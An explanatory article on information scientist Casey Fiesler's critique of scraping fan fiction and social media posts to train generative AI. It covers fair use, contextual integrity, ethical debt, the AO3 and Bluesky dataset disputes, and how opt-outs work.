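# Casey Fiesler's critique of scraping creative work to train generative AI

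## Casey Fiesler and the dispute over scraped work

Casey Fiesler is an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder who studies technology ethics, internet law and online communities. Much of Fiesler's recent work concerns generative AI, software that produces text, images or other material on request. Companies build these systems largely by scraping, which means automatically copying large amounts of material from websites, and they have seldom asked the people who made it. Writers and artists object that the companies took their work without consent, credit or payment. The companies reply that they used what was publicly available. The dispute involves fan fiction writers on Archive of Our Own (AO3), ordinary social media users, and authors and publishers who have gone to court.

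Fiesler came to the dispute with training in both law and computing. Fiesler's curriculum vitae (2024) lists a law degree from Vanderbilt in 2009, a doctorate in human-centered computing from Georgia Tech in 2015, and an appointment to the Colorado faculty that same year. Fiesler's website lists the current post as associate professor and William R. Payden Endowed Professor in the Department of Information Science, with a courtesy appointment in computer science. Fiesler also teaches the public through short videos on TikTok and other platforms as @professorcasey, and in August 2025 launched an online AI ethics syllabus made mostly of those videos.

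In 2008, while a law student, Fiesler published an article on how the social norms of fan communities could inform the rules for user-made content. Later papers examine how people who remix other people's work understand copyright (2014), how fans designed AO3 (2016), and how social media sites regulate scraping in their terms of service (2020). All of these predate ChatGPT, so while they are good evidence of how Fiesler thinks about copying and permission, they are only indirect evidence of a view on AI training. Fiesler also has a tie to one party in the dispute. A Silicon Flatirons profile, *Casey Fiesler*, lists Fiesler as a member of the legal committee of the Organization for Transformative Works, the nonprofit that runs AO3 and defends fan works legally.

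### How a web page becomes training data

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages and follows their links to find more. If someone posts a short story on a public website, a crawler can download it along with the menus, comments and adverts around it. Some AI companies run their own crawlers, and many also use Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of material from billions of web pages, as Tech Policy Press notes in *Data scraping makes AI systems possible, but at whose expense*. Platform owners don't need to crawl their own sites because they already have the posts. Platforms both train their own models on these posts and license them to AI firms, according to *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a Texas Law Review article.

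A raw crawl is mostly clutter, so engineers filter it. Their software strips out page code and navigation, removes duplicates and spam, sorts text by language and scores what remains for quality. Some developers also drop all text from sites on their blocklists. The usual filters measure properties of the text, so they don't establish who wrote a story or whether the writer would mind its use, and they may remove a note at the top asking readers not to repost it.

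The remaining text or images become training data, from which a generative model learns the patterns it uses to produce new output. For a language model, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of the story and predicts the next token. The training program compares that prediction with the token the author wrote, then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the right token slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. In *#Chatterbots*, a 2024 University of Colorado Boulder article about companies' rush to use chatbots, Fiesler describes large language models as "what word comes next?" systems that do not retrieve information. Many image generators learn instead by removing noise that the training program has added to captioned pictures, but this also produces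 a set of adjusted numbers.

This is why a writer can seldom get one story out of a finished model. Deleting the story from the dataset is easy, but it affects only models trained afterwards. An existing model has no file to delete, because training on the story changed a great many parameters slightly, and training on millions of other texts changed the same ones. Models do memorise some passages, especially ones that recur often in the data, and can reproduce them almost word for word. The sure remedy is to retrain the model without the story, but few companies would pay to do that over one complaint. Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, are approximate, and it is hard to prove that they leave nothing of the story behind. A company can also block certain outputs, but this doesn't change the parameters. It is therefore much cheaper to honour an objection before the crawl than after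 training.

### Whether it was legal, agreed to, or fitting

People who argue about scraping often conflate three questions: whether the use is legal, whether the creator consented to it, and whether it fits the setting in which the creator shared the work. The answers can differ for the same act of copying.

Legality in the United States turns mostly on fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. A court weighs four factors:

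- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it adds something new or merely substitutes for the original;
- the nature of the copyrighted work, since creative works get stronger protection than factual ones;
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that portion was;
- the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

There is no formula for combining them, and judges decide case by case.

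Whether writers agreed is a separate question, because fair use exists for cases where nobody gave permission. Amanda Levendowski, a law professor at Georgetown, said on a panel with Fiesler at Silicon Flatirons' *Generative AI and Copyright Conference* in October 2023 that, in the right circumstances, a fair use requires no consent, compensation or credit. A company that wins on fair use has therefore shown only that it did not need the writer's permission, not that it had it. Consent can also be more nuanced than a court ruling. *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (2024) deliberately leaves the law aside and reports interviews with 33 creative writers about how they reason about training and under what conditions, if any, they would agree to it.

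Contextual integrity, an idea of the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, is the standard tool for judging whether a use of information fits its setting. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Nissenbaum describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it passes. Changing any one of these can make a proper flow improper. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's illness, but telling the patient's employer the same facts breaks the norms. On this account, the fact that a work is public does little to determine whether a use of it is proper. When a fan posts a story for other fans to read free and comment on, and a company feeds it to a commercial model, the story reaches a different recipient on different terms.

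The legal scholars Solove and Hartzog make a parallel argument about privacy in *The Great Scrape* (2025). They contend that scrapers treat all publicly available data as free to take, and that public availability should not excuse them from privacy law. But their argument concerns personal information, as Nissenbaum's theory originally did, and a short story may contain very little of it. Extending either idea to creative work requires assuming that an author's expectations about a work deserve some of the respect owed to a person's expectations about private facts.

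Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, breaching existing norms counts against a new practice, but the practice can still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old norms did. Search engines also copied everyone's pages without asking, and many writers came to welcome it because search sent them readers. Whether AI training benefits the settings it draws on has to be asked separately for each one.

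Fiesler has used the slogan "data is people" as a heading for talks on research ethics since 2018. In an October 2023 keynote, Fiesler widened the theme to ethics and ownership in "research and AI uses of public data". In a January 2024 lecture listed in Georgia Tech's *Upcoming Events* (2024), Fiesler again started with the people in data, then turned to ethical debt.

### Ethical debt

Fiesler developed the idea of ethical debt with Natalie Garrett, then a doctoral student at Colorado. In 2020 the two presented a workshop paper on it and wrote an essay for WIRED, *Ethical Tech Starts with Addressing Ethical Debt*. In an interview for ATIH's *Changemakers*, Garrett traces the idea to work with startups in Boulder. Product teams short of time or money took shortcuts and called the repairs they would need later "technical debt." Garrett saw teams neglect social harms for the same reasons.

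Fiesler defines both technical debt and ethical debt in the 2022 slides *Innovating like an optimist, preparing like a pessimist*. Technical debt is the implied cost of future bug fixes when a team picks an easy solution over a better, slower one. Ethical debt is the implied cost of not considering social and ethical harms now, on the assumption that you can fix them once you know what they are.

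The comparison is weakest in that assumption, which Fiesler and Garrett both challenge. Garrett points out that repairing harm and winning back trust is harder than rewriting code. In *Intervention! How Ethical Speculation Could Prevent Future Tech Trouble*, a University of Colorado Boulder interview about this research, Fiesler says that by the time a company sees what went wrong, "it's too late because the harm is already done."

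The other difference is who bears the consequences. Fiesler developed this point in an April 2023 essay for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public. The World Economic Forum also published it as *As AI develops rapidly, what is the future ethical cost?*. A firm with sloppy code will eventually have to spend its own engineers' time on it, but Fiesler argues that the people who create ethical debt rarely suffer its effects. The essay mentions bias, misinformation, loss of privacy, exploited labour and lost jobs, and notes that harms from technology often fall hardest on marginalised groups with few members in the computing professions. Outsiders also tend to be the ones who find the harm. External researchers discovered racial bias in commercial facial analysis systems and in a medical risk algorithm that was being applied to around 200 million Americans.

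The essay does not mention scraping or copyright, so applying it to training data is an inference, though a fairly natural one. A company that scrapes without asking saves time and money, and people outside the company bear any resulting loss. A story can't readily be removed from a trained model, so the company can't repay in kind, but it can pay money or behave differently next time. The metaphor presupposes a harm, however, and people disagree about how much training harms a writer whose story was one among billions of pages.

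Fiesler's remedy is to speculate about harms in advance. In *Black Mirror* Writers' Room, a classroom exercise named after the television series, students take a present-day problem such as algorithmic bias or online privacy, push it one step further into the future, and work out how to avoid that future. Fiesler likens this to "issue spotting" in law school, where students learn to identify possible legal problems in a complicated set of facts. A five-year, $549,513 grant from the US National Science Foundation has supported work on turning the approach into a toolkit for designers.

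Developers can object that nobody can foresee every use of a new technology. Fiesler addressed this objection in 2018, after a group of computer scientists proposed that computing researchers discuss the possible negative effects of their work in their papers. Some scientists complained that they could not know what bad things might happen. In *Black Mirror, Light Mirror*, published by How We Get To Next, Fiesler called this "a fair point" and also the reason to teach speculation.

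By 2023 Fiesler's answer was firmer. Fiesler still granted that AI is "designed to produce the unforeseen", but called it disingenuous to suggest that technologists cannot accurately speculate about many of the consequences, given how many earlier cases they can learn from. Microsoft, for instance, almost immediately shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it produced misogynist and white supremacist messages. In 2024 Fiesler added that undergraduates come up with the likely failures themselves when they hear some of the ways companies planned to use AI. The designer Bowles similarly argues in *From unintended to unconsidered* that looking for harms and spotting some is better than not looking, even though you won't spot them all.

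This seems to answer the objection, since it requires only that many harms repeat. It is less certain to work as a remedy. Fiesler and the doctoral researcher Shamika Klassen found that the exercise benefits computing students, but that doesn't show that it changes what a company releases. The 2022 slides also include a passage from their study warning that people rely on their own experience, and picture a middle-class white user, unless someone prompts them carefully.

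Foresight helps only if people act on it. Fiesler has said that many ethical problems in technology are unintentional, because people fail to see the harm. Yet the 2023 essay opens with an internal email, reported by The New York Times, in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that could be fixed later. The executive seems to have chosen speed over caution, and imagining the harms would not have changed that choice. Scraping raises the same difficulty. Companies didn't need science fiction to guess that some writers would object, and a company in doubt could have asked them. Fiesler doesn't rely on foresight alone, and also argues in the essay that AI development needs to slow down. In the university interview, Fiesler adds that companies face pressure from bad publicity and from losing good staff who care about a firm's ethical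 reputation.

### The AI help that Fiesler accepts

Fiesler criticises how generative AI is trained but does not oppose the technology. In a podcast episode from the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center, *Creative Speculation*, Fiesler said that criticising technology is different from being against it, and that the desire to improve it came from a love of technology. At the October 2023 conference, Fiesler expected generative AI both to replace people and to assist them, thought any replacement would probably be bad, and held employers responsible: "AI isn't doing anything. People are firing you."

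Fiesler's example of good assistance came from Dungeons & Dragons, a tabletop game in which one player invents a world for the others to explore. Fiesler would not want AI to help invent that world, because that is the creative part and the part worth looking forward to. But Fiesler would happily write 100 words about a minor character, leave ChatGPT the chore of turning them into a character sheet (the page of abilities and statistics that the rules call for), and fix any mistakes. In 2024 Fiesler also accepted chatbots as a source of ideas for a writer stuck on a draft, but ruled them out for legal, medical or business advice and for social media exchanges that ought to take place between people.

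These judgments concern how people use a finished model and don't address how the company obtained its training data. A chatbot can fill in a character sheet because its training data included material that players and publishers wrote about the game. Someone can be glad of the help and still think the company should have asked those writers first.

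## Fan fiction from Archive of Our Own in training data

Fan fiction tells new stories using characters or settings from existing books, films, games and television shows. Archive of Our Own (AO3) hosts these stories for free and held about 18 million by late 2026. Readers and crawlers can open most of them without an account. Fan writers were among the first creators to complain that AI companies had used their work, according to The Verge's *Fanfiction writers battle AI, one scrape at a time*.

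### The Sudowrite test

Many fans learned about the scraping from an experiment with an erotic genre called the Omegaverse. Its characters are Alphas, Betas or Omegas, who recognise one another by scent and usually mate for life. The genre began among fans of the television series *Supernatural* and spread across fan fiction. Rose Eveleth described the experiment for WIRED in *The Fanfic Sex Trope That Caught a Plundering AI Red-Handed* (2023). A fan writer known as kafetheresu typed a sentence about the "social balance between Alphas and Omegas" into Sudowrite, a writing tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. Sudowrite continued the story with a hero, Steve, who was an omega. Eveleth then tried a line in which a scent reminds Harry of "one particular Alpha", and in Sudowrite's continuation Harry wondered whether the alpha had found his mate.

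The second result is stronger evidence because the prompt did not mention mates, while the first mostly rearranged words that the fan had supplied. Two short completions are still limited evidence. They make it likely that GPT-3 had learned the genre's conventions from somewhere, but not necessarily from fan fiction, since werewolf romances also have alphas and mates.

Eveleth's conclusion that it could only have learned them from fan fiction sites such as AO3 is too strong. *How Omegaverse Came to Dominate Fanfiction*, an essay on the media scholar Henry Jenkins's website, notes that by March 2023 the Omegaverse had reached romance publishing, The New York Times and a video essay with over 3.5 million views. Some of this attention came too late for GPT-3's original training data, most of which OpenAI took from crawls made between 2016 and 2019, but fans had been posting Omegaverse stories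 on other sites for years. A completion can't show which site or story the model learned from.

Better evidence came from AO3, which found that Common Crawl contained material from the site. OpenAI trained GPT-3 largely on a filtered version of Common Crawl, so the model very probably learned from some AO3 stories, though outsiders, including Sudowrite, can't tell which ones passed the filters. James Yu, Sudowrite's chief technology officer, had not heard of the Omegaverse before the fan's post. Yu said the company would gladly try a system for paying writers, but OpenAI offered none.

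### Blocking crawlers and asking for an opt-out

In December 2022, AO3 added code to ask Common Crawl not to scrape the site again. Common Crawl's policy is to honour such requests, but other scrapers can ignore them. In a statement published by mid-May 2023, AO3 said it also limits how fast visitors can load pages and watches for abusive traffic. It did not try to block all scraping, because search engines and academic researchers rely on the same techniques, as do fans saving stories to the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.

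These measures apply only to future copying. AO3 said that it could not undo past collection or "remove AO3's content from existing datasets". It suggested that worried writers lock their stories so that only logged-in users could see them, though this also shuts out readers without accounts. *New currents*, an article in the fan studies journal Transformative Works and Cultures, reports that a number of fans did so and gave scraping as their reason. One fan wrote on Reddit that they had never liked the idea of hiding work but had locked everything anyway.

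The legal committee of the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW) told the US Copyright Office that users should be able to opt out of having their works in AI training sets. Many fans thought this was too weak. In the comments on *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, the OTW's copy of the AO3 statement, one fan demanded an opt-in system instead. The fan argued that opt-out leaves writers to protect themselves, when many don't know that anyone is using their work and others have died.

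The anger also came from an interview in which Betsy Rosenblatt, a law professor who chaired the committee, welcomed the prospect of AI learning from fan fiction, and from AO3's statement that it would not ban AI-generated stories. Writers threatened to pull their work from the site, according to Futurism's *Is the internet ready for AI-generated fan fiction?*. Fiesler's profile lists membership of the same committee, but this doesn't mean that Fiesler shares the committee's position or Rosenblatt's views.

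### The 2025 upload

In April 2025 a user called nyuuzyou scraped 12.6 million AO3 stories and posted them as a dataset on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The scrape reportedly included every unlocked story in a range of more than 63 million AO3 ID numbers, and nyuuzyou had also scraped six smaller art and writing sites. Minkel (2025) recounts in *Where the Wild Stories Are* that critics who raised ethics got an image in reply that read "Ethics: Not needed when you have LLMs" (large language models). Someone on Tumblr built a search engine so that writers could check whether their usernames were in the dataset.

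*Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, a page on the fan wiki Fanlore, gives a timeline. PaperDemon, one of the smaller sites, broke the news on 15 April. Fans and the affected sites sent DMCA notices, which are formal requests under US copyright law for a website to remove infringing material. By 23 April, Hugging Face had deleted or disabled all the datasets, but nyuuzyou had already put copies on ModelScope, a Chinese platform, and on a personal website hosted in Russia. The ModelScope copy was gone within hours, while the one in Russia, where a US takedown notice could not practically be enforced, stayed up. Nyuuzyou also formally contested the notices.

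One defender of the upload argued that OTW had no right to send takedown notices because it doesn't own the stories. The argument has some merit, since US law requires a notice to come from the copyright owner or someone acting with the owner's authority, and AO3's writers keep their copyright. But it fails against a notice that a writer sends about their own story. A fan writer owns whatever is original in a story, including its wording and any new characters, provided that the story uses its source lawfully. The defender also claimed fair use, which is a question for the courts.

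Another defender, with the username kalomaze, compared the protest to attacking a local clinic out of anger at big pharma, because large AI companies had trained on such material long before and disclosed less about it. That is a fair complaint about the protesters' choice of target, but it does not excuse the upload, which gave anyone with a computer a ready-made collection of other people's stories.

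### Copies outside AO3's control

AO3 went offline after a security incident on 29 October 2026 and did not return until 15 November. Readers pooled their downloaded stories in shared Google Drives, which outraged some authors, according to the Associated Press report *Fans cheer as popular online platform for spinoff stories nears full return* (Keaten, 2026). Ganesh, a 17-year-old in India, built a searchable copy of the archive, ao3.life, using AI agents on 40 virtual machines to search the web for stories.

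The site lasted about a day. It had 126,592 visitors and more than 2,000 takedown requests before Ganesh closed it and posted *An apology from Ganesh*. The older stories had come from "this arcane dataset from years ago". Ganesh believed the agents had found datasets on Hugging Face and Kaggle, another data-sharing platform. Ganesh later published a list of more than 70,000 links and sources. The apology does not name the datasets, so it does not show whether the 2025 upload was among them.

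At least one author found locked stories there too, according to *Vibe Coded AO3 Clone Site Down After Fanfic Authors Buried It* (Cole, 2026). Locking a story hinders crawlers, but AO3 has a download button on every story, so a logged-in reader can still save a locked one and share the file.

Ganesh charged for AI-narrated audiobooks after the first three minutes and promised authors 91% of the profits. The offer did little to calm fan writers, who have particular reasons for not wanting to be paid at all. Fiesler has studied those reasons for years.

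### Fiesler's research on fandom

Fiesler seems to have said little in public specifically about AO3 stories as training data. Three studies of fandom from before ChatGPT are the best, though indirect, guide to her views.

In 2016 Fiesler, Shannon Morrison and Amy Bruckman published a study of AO3's design, for which they interviewed 28 of its users and developers. Fans, most of them women, had built the site and designed its features around their community's values. One feature, orphaning, lets writers permanently remove their name from a story but leave it up for readers. This eases a conflict between two things fans care about, an author's control over a work and the work's survival. Writers can also delete a story. Neither option affects a copy in a training set, so scraping takes away choices that AO3's designers deliberately gave writers.

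Fiesler and Bruckman looked at copying more directly in a study published in 2019. They interviewed fan creators about their unwritten rules and found strong agreement, even though the law on fan works is unclear. Under these rules, fans should give credit and should not pass off someone else's work as their own or profit from fan works. Fans followed the rules partly because they identified strongly with fandom and cared what other fans thought of them. Fiesler and Bruckman concluded that a community's formal rules work better when they support its existing norms than when outsiders impose them.

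Commercial AI training conflicts with these norms. A language model can't list the stories that influenced a given sentence, so it can't give credit, and the company sells access to the model. Rosenblatt summed up the fan view for WIRED: "no one should get paid for this, but everyone should know what's mine." The 2019 findings also suggest that fans' complaints have had so little effect on AI companies because disapproval works on people who want to remain in good standing as fans, and the companies have no such standing.

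It may not work as well within fandom as it once did, either. In *The Endless Appetite for Fanfiction* (2024), the journalist Elizabeth Minkel described an influx of readers who have few ties to the fandoms they read about and treat stories as "content". The shared drives of 2026 fit that description. In a poll on the pirate archive ao3.life, 3,184 visitors said that the site made them happy and 3,057 said that it did not. These visitors are not a fair sample of fandom, but the split makes it hard to speak of one community with one view. *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction's Deep Divisions* (Minkel, 2026) traces the rift between readers and writers to changes that had been building for years.

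For the third study, a 2020 paper on research ethics, Brianna Dym and Fiesler interviewed and surveyed fans about researchers and journalists who collect public fandom data, often without asking. Many fans worried that their work would reach the wrong audience and expose them to harassment or a loss of privacy. Dym and Fiesler recommended that researchers take these concerns into account even when anyone can read the material.

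A writer who posts a story on the open web may still have reason to object to who reads it. The writer may leave the story unlocked so that a stranger who loves the same show can find it, but use a pseudonym because it deals with sexuality or a painful experience that the writer's family or employer knows nothing about. Hayley Krueger, a fan writer, told WIRED that many people use fan fiction to work through difficult personal subjects. In practice, such a writer relies on outsiders taking little interest. Contextual integrity applies here because the writer shared the story on the understanding that other fans would read it as fans.

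The privacy argument applies more strongly to the 2025 upload than to training itself. A journalist who quotes a story can lead readers to its author, and the uploaded dataset let people search by username, but a model trained on millions of stories will seldom identify anyone. Fiesler's findings on credit and commerce are more useful than those on privacy for arguing against training alone.

### Fans who borrow and object to borrowing

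Fan writers use other people's characters without permission, so some critics consider their complaints about scraping hypocritical. Zora Zine's *fanfiction after ai* raises this paradox.

Under the norms that Fiesler and Bruckman recorded, fans name their source, add something of their own and give the result away. A novelist whose character appears in a fan's story can see who wrote it and what it came from, and loses few if any sales to it. But a writer whose story was used to train a commercial model gets no credit and may face competition from the model's output.

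Nyuuzyou did not charge for the dataset and said where the stories came from, but fans were still furious, so money and credit can't be their whole objection. They also minded that nobody had asked them and that their stories now appeared outside the site where they had chosen to post them. Some novelists feel the same way about fan fiction based on their books. Anne Rice, for example, fought to keep it off the web. A fan who thinks Rice was wrong can't consistently hold that every use of a story needs its author's permission. The fan has to argue that writing one new story about a vampire differs in kind from copying 12.6 million stories. It plausibly does, but that argument depends on scale and purpose as well as consent.

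Fans also have a practical reason to be careful about invoking copyright, because their own stories depend on fair use. Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI* considers whether stricter enforcement against scrapers could endanger fan works. That risk may help explain why OTW asked for an opt-out.

### What writers say when researchers ask them

For *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, Katy Gero and colleagues interviewed 33 people, including fan fiction writers, novelists, memoirists and poets. They chose creative writers partly because earlier experiments had found book-length writing to be among the most valuable training data. The writers valued the human element in creative writing, and they wanted respect for their work and support for the chain of people who make such writing possible. They were also realistic about how little control they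 had. On the whole, power imbalances troubled them more than the technology did. Interviews with 33 people can bring out these reasons in detail but can't show how common each one is.

*Fanfiction in the Age of AI* (2025) covers a larger group, 157 active readers and writers of fan fiction, and mainly concerns stories made with AI. Their responses ranged from cautious acceptance of AI as a creative aid to worries about authenticity, ethics and the loss of social connection. They wanted people who use AI to be open about it. These responses are milder than the protests of 2023 and 2025 would suggest, but 157 people can't represent a site with millions of users. Someone may also accept a friend's use of a chatbot and still resent how a company trained it.

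Both studies found that attitudes vary from person to person, which is a reason to ask each writer for permission. Gizmodo published an account by a fan writer who was never asked and had only recently realised that their stories "hadn’t stayed on AO3".

### A dataset built by asking

In 2025 Natasha Johnson, Amanda Bertsch and colleagues released FicSim, a dataset of long, recent stories from AO3. They asked each author for permission first and treated that consent as ongoing. FicSim tests whether AI models can tell how similar two long works of fiction are. It scores similarity along 12 dimensions, drawing on the labels authors gave their own stories, and specialists in digital humanities checked the results.

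This approach had practical benefits as well as ethical ones. Out-of-copyright books are easy to obtain, but models have usually seen them in training, which makes them a poor test. Recent fan fiction is less likely to have been in the training data, and its authors know better than anyone what their stories are about.

Asking permission limits how much text can be collected. A test set can be useful with a small number of carefully chosen stories, but the companies that train language models want as much text as they can get. At one minute per request, asking permission for each of the 12.6 million stories in the 2025 upload would take 210,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work, not counting the time to read replies. Writing once to each author would shorten the job, and a checkbox on AO3 would eliminate nearly all of it. But a checkbox would yield only the stories of writers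 who ticked it, and after the past few years many writers would probably leave it blank.

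## Public posts, consent and opt-outs

On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, uploaded a dataset of one million public posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. Hundreds of users objected that nobody had asked them. Van Strien took the dataset down the next day and apologised for violating "principles of transparency and consent in data collection", according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024).

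Each post in the dataset included the time it was posted and its author's account identifier, and van Strien had also published a tool for finding users by that identifier. *Someone made a dataset of one million Bluesky posts*, 404 Media's first report on the dataset, describes arguments about politics, talk of concerts and a lot of adult content, and says the set probably included posts that people had since deleted. Van Strien intended it for training and testing language models and for research on moderation and posting patterns. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* notes that the project page ruled out impersonating users or extracting their personal information. Anyone who had downloaded the file could ignore those restrictions.

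The withdrawal backfired, and a week later 404 Media reported in *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* that Hugging Face hosted datasets of two million, eight million and 298 million posts, and at least six others. Some of their makers were trolling. The maker of the largest told objectors, in an imaginary dialogue, "Then don't post." Copying was easy because Bluesky publishes all activity on the site in a feed that any programmer can read.

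*A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* defends van Strien's intentions and openness, and reports that many of Hugging Face's researchers ended up on anti-AI blocklists. It seems unfair that van Strien faced such anger when a company secretly reading the same feed would have faced none. But van Strien could have been more careful. Earlier that year, misinformation researchers who used 235 million Bluesky posts anonymised them and told people how to ask to be excluded.

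Fiesler does not seem to have commented publicly on the Bluesky dataset. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Fiesler calls a University of Zurich experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit, posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. Fiesler's complaint was about deceiving and manipulating people, so it has little bearing on copying their posts.

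In the 2019 essay *Scientists Like Me Are Studying Your Tweets*, published by How We Get To Next, Fiesler argues that researchers should consider what a post says, how vulnerable its author is and how they plan to use it, as well as whether it is public. Two of the examples concern training data. Researchers used dating profile photos to train an algorithm that guesses sexual orientation from a face, and others used YouTube videos of gender transition to train facial recognition. The people in the videos had shared them to help others in their community, and feared that the research would lead to technology for identifying trans people. Fiesler was writing about researchers and image classifiers, before ChatGPT, but rejects the idea that a public post is free for any use.

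### What Twitter users told Fiesler

The essay draws on a July 2016 survey of Twitter users, which Fiesler and Proferes reported in *“Participant” Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018). They recruited respondents through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site that pays people for small online tasks, and analysed the answers of 268 who mainly used public accounts. Of these, 61.2% had not known that researchers sometimes study tweets. The survey also asked how they would feel about various uses of their tweets in research. The last column of this table is an inference about AI training, which the survey did not cover.

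| Use of the tweet in research | Uncomfortable | Usual in AI training? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers never told you | 66.8% | Yes |
| You had since deleted the tweet | 63.8% | Sometimes |
| They used your entire Twitter history | 48.5% | Often, when a platform trains on its own users |
| They analysed it with millions of others | 21.3% | Yes |
| A program analysed it and no researcher read it | 16.9% | Mostly |

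Critics of AI companies could cite the first three rows, while the companies could cite the last two. Fiesler and Proferes warn that people may be wrong to feel safe in a large dataset, since others can sometimes still identify them. Some respondents were willing to have their tweets used because the purpose was science, and some objected to anyone profiting from their tweets, so the figures may well understate discomfort with commercial training. The sample was mostly American and does not represent all Twitter users.

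Nearly two-thirds of respondents (64.9%) said researchers should not use tweets without permission. Yet 53.4% said they would agree if a researcher asked to use one of their tweets, and only 13.8% would refuse outright. Evidently many people who would agree still want to be asked, which an opt-out does not require.

### What users agree to when they sign up

A platform can answer that its users agreed when they accepted its terms of service, but Fiesler's research suggests that users rarely read those terms. For *Reality and Perception of Copyright Terms of Service for Online Content Creation*, Fiesler, Lampe and Bruckman (2016) analysed the copyright terms of 30 websites and surveyed 410 Americans about the sites they used. The terms averaged 3,851 words and were written at the reading level of a second-year college student. Participants said they had read them in only 11% of cases, and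 Fiesler and colleagues suspected that even this figure was too high.

Participants guessed the obvious terms well. When a site's terms gave it the right to display a user's work, 93% of answers were correct. But only 42% were correct about a site's right to modify the work, and 38% about its right to transfer the licence or license the work to others. Both figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions. People who said they had read the terms scored only slightly higher than those who hadn't.

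The survey predates the sale of posts for AI training, so applying it to those sales is again an inference. A platform that wants to supply posts to an AI company needs some right to pass them on, and terms granting that kind of right surprised respondents most. Such a licence may make the deal lawful, but it is poor evidence that users knowingly accepted it. Users do object when they notice such terms. Bloomberg Government's *Privacy, AI Fears Jolt Companies to Rewrite Legal Terms of Use* (2025) reports that Adobe, Zoom and the video editor CapCut all reversed, rewrote or clarified their terms after users got angry.

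Terms of service also set out what outsiders may collect. In *No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers*, Fiesler, Beard and Keegan (2020) reviewed the terms of 116 social media sites as they stood in November 2017. They found that 63 sites banned automated collection. Only four of these mentioned any particular purpose, and two of those four made an exception for search engines and noncommercial archives. Most of the bans therefore applied regardless of purpose, to disease researchers as well as spammers. They concluded that breaking a site's terms is not always unethical, and that collecting data is not ethical merely because the terms allow it. Fiesler returned to the subject with Zimmer and Vitak in a 2026 column, *Research Ethics*, which starts from the difference between ethics and law.

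By the same reasoning, an AI company can't justify scraping a site just by showing that its terms permit it. A ban doesn't necessarily protect users either, because the platform can waive it. The 2020 paper gives the example of PatientsLikeMe, a health forum that ordered a marketing firm to stop scraping it in 2010. The forum's users were alarmed to learn that it was protecting its ownership of their posts more than their privacy. According to Surfshark (2026), a company that sells privacy software, Reddit now forbids unauthorised scraping but signed contracts with Google and OpenAI in 2024, reportedly worth $203 million, and gives users no way to opt out.

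### How opt-outs work

The oldest kind of opt-out is robots.txt, a text file that a website's owner places at a standard address. It lists the pages that each named crawler should leave alone. Two lines are enough to exclude CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. But compliance is voluntary, and the owner must know a crawler's name to single it out. Only the owner can edit the file, so someone who posts on a large platform can't change it. It would not have stopped van Strien, who took the posts from Bluesky's feed without crawling any pages.

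Some platforms instead let users opt out through a setting. LinkedIn's stops the company and its affiliates from training on a member's posts in future but "does not affect training that has already taken place", according to a company help page quoted by Fortune (2024). Such a setting restricts only the platform that offers it. David Evan Harris, who teaches AI ethics at Berkeley, told PolitiFact that Americans have no standardised legal right to opt out of AI training, as people in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and South Korea do. Opting out is also easy to get wrong; one post on X told people to opt out of Meta's AI with a form that is only for reporting answers that contain someone's personal information.

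The European Union gives some opt-outs legal force. Its 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (computer analysis) unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that right. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable, and lawyers dispute whether a sentence in ordinary language is enough. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. Research organisations can still mine works for scientific purposes even if the author objects. Some posts are too short or unoriginal for copyright to protect, but EU data protection law may protect those that contain personal data. The lawyer Neil Brown told 404 Media that this law does not make data free to use just because it is public, though it doesn't apply to every scraper.

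Under an opt-in system, a company may use only the posts of people who have agreed. This can also fail if a platform gets their consent through a pop-up that people click through without reading.

Fiesler seems to have published no view on opt-outs from AI training. Fiesler and Proferes recommended that researchers ask permission wherever they reasonably can, and thought that even offering a chance to opt out would be good practice. They also suggested that platforms let users mark in their profiles which kinds of research they accept. In 2025 Bluesky proposed similar account settings covering AI training, but compliance by scrapers would be voluntary.

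### One post, from upload to model

Suppose someone writes a long public post in January about caring for a parent with dementia. In February a crawler copies the page, and in March the crawler's operator publishes the whole crawl. An AI company downloads the crawl in April, trains a model on it from June to August, and releases the model in September.

An opt-out in January, before the crawl, works if the platform's robots.txt disallows the crawler and the crawler obeys, although another user may have copied the post to a site with no such file. By March, the post has already been crawled. Deleting it removes it from the platform and from later crawls, but not from the copy of the crawl that has already been published. In May, the company could still check whether the page exists or now carries a rights reservation, and drop the post if necessary, but robots.txt doesn't require it to. An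 objection in October can affect only the next model.

If a platform trains its own model, its opt-out setting can work only until the platform assembles the training data. The writer has to act before there is any sign that someone wants the post. Fiesler wrote in a 2019 essay that researchers can't put the whole burden on users or expect them to foresee every harm. She was not discussing opt-outs from AI training, but they put much of that burden on users.

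### The case for open scraping

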